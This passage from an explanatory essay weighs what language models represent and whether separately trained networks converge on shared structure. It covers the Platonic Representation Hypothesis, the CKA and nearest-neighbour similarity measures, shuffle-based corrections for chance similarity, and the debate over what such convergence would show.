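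Chess is also an unusually easy case. Its rules define it completely, and AlphaZero trained on real games of chess rather than on data about something else. AlphaZero plays so well that its choice of a move is good evidence that the move is strong. A chemist who learned an unfamiliar concept from a network would have no comparable standard to check it against, and would have to make materials to test it.

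### What is a language model a model of?

A language network's inputs and outputs are pieces of text, so it is less obvious what its target is. Ruyant considers several answers, one of which is that the network represents the structure of a natural language. Some evidence supports this. Researchers have found attention heads in BERT that follow particular grammatical relations, and distances between BERT's activations that match distances in linguists' diagrams of a sentence. Ruyant accepts that parts of such a network may well be similar to parts of a language. But the network also contains facts about planets and habits of politeness, and companies filter its training text and then tune it to behave like a helpful assistant. The network as a whole therefore doesn't resemble any one natural thing.

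Ruyant concludes that the network represents a class of appropriate texts, where its makers decide what counts as appropriate. When a user talks to a chatbot, the network helps her imagine how a certain conversation would go. He also rejects the view that the network represents the world through language, as an encyclopedia does. Many tokens are fragments, such as the "und" and "es" in "undesired", which don't stand for anything in the world. The network also learned from texts and not from direct measurements, and its makers call it a model of language.

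On this view, finding a direction for "true" with a probe tells us something about which sentences belong in such texts. We can draw conclusions about Paris or the moon only if we also assume that appropriate texts are usually accurate.

Ruyant's argument from fragments is weak, since the letters in an encyclopedia don't stand for anything either. His emphasis on norms raises a more serious problem. He says people who treat chatbots as sources of facts are misusing them, but he also allows that established use can help determine a model's target. If companies train networks to answer factual questions correctly, and people routinely rely on the answers, a norm of accuracy about the world may already exist. The same network can also have different targets for different users. A linguist who studies BERT to learn about English agreement is following the norms of linguistics, whatever BERT's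 makers intended.

### Do separately trained networks find the same structure?

So far, each case has involved one network, or a few networks trained for the same purpose. A more ambitious argument compares many networks. If hidden layers pick up structure that is really in the world, networks with different designs should pick up the same structure. Convergence between networks therefore looks like evidence for structural realism, which *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* defines as the view that science discovers structures in nature. The paper contrasts this with structural idealism, the view that people impose structures to organise experience and make predictions.

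In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that as networks became larger and better at standard tasks, their activations became more alike, even when one network had learned from images and the other from text. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this happens because the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data.

We can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because their units differ. Instead, researchers give both networks the same inputs, or matching pictures and captions, and compare how the activations relate to one another. Suppose each network has a layer with one unit:

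| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

A local measure, mutual nearest neighbours, asks whether each input has the same closest neighbours in both networks. Here the agreement is perfect, since "dog" is next to "wolf" in both, and so on. But in network A the animals are closer to the vehicles, while in B they are closer to the fruit. A global measure takes account of this. In centred kernel alignment (CKA), $X$ and $Y$ are tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and with each unit's average subtracted:

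$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y \rVert_F}$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. CKA is 1 for identical tables and about 0.02 for networks A and B.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the world. With $n$ inputs, the squared correlation between two unrelated units averages about $1/(n-1)$, and CKA adds up these chance matches over every pair of units. In the simplest case, the score for two unrelated layers is roughly their width divided by the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.05 for layers of 50 units and 0.1 for layers of 100. Chance affects nearest-neighbour comparisons much less. If we count ten neighbours for each input,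 the overlap expected by chance is 10/999, or about 1%, whatever the width.

Greater depth also makes a chance match more likely, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs for one network, so that its activation for "dog" might be paired with the other's for "lorry". They recalculated the score over many shuffles, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time, and counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling normally produces. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for the global measures. Networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, even between images and text, but not on how far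 apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

Later papers question how to read this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the surviving measures differ from the others in more than scale, because they compare which items are neighbours rather than how similar items are. "Local" may therefore be the wrong word for what converges. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the criteria for agreement in a single mathematical ordering, a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top, but its evidence is overlap between neighbours, which is near the bottom. The six words above show how large that gap can be. Still, the loss of a trend after correction doesn't prove that global structure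 isn't converging, since a threshold that rises with depth could hide a small but real trend.

Shuffling also can't rule out every uninteresting source of similarity. Two untrained networks with the same design, given the same inputs, may well produce related activations, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in each network. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language networks with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised networks and 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the similarity remaining after training is a residue of shared design and shared data. These scores don't establish the part about shared design, because training may have removed much of the original similarity and created a different kind, and one score for each condition can't show whether that happened. But a high CKA between trained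 networks is clearly not enough to show that they learned the same thing about the world.

### What would convergence show?

Suppose future work removes all of these problems and networks still agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as already overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the networks are converging to. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity scores couldn't settle this, because comparing networks doesn't solve the problem that error poses for causal theories of content. If two networks both respond to foxes at dusk as they do to cats, they agree perfectly, but we still don't know whether the response to foxes is an error or foxes are part of what the activation stands for.

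Landau and Keren think the correction by Gröger and colleagues gives this worry practical force, because larger networks have more spurious correlations between activations and the properties they might represent. But Gröger and colleagues' result concerns chance similarity between two networks, which better statistics can remove. The problem about content would remain even if every correlation were perfect and genuine. To address it, Landau and Keren recommend looking at what an activation does for the network in a particular task, and which later parts of the network use it.

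They also note that the Platonic hypothesis has a weaker reading, in which networks converge on a model of whatever process generated their observations. This reading is more plausible, but that process includes people, who tend to photograph and write about the same things and to sort them in the same ways. An image network and a language network could therefore both represent dogs as close to wolves either because the animals are alike or because people treat them as alike.

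We could separate these explanations by varying the source of the data. If agreement comes from human choices, it should weaken when one of the networks is trained on measurements that nobody selected or labelled with those categories in mind, such as DNA sequences sampled from soil or seawater. If the two networks still grouped the same organisms together, and biologists then found that these organisms shared a trait recorded in neither dataset, the agreement would be evidence about nature.
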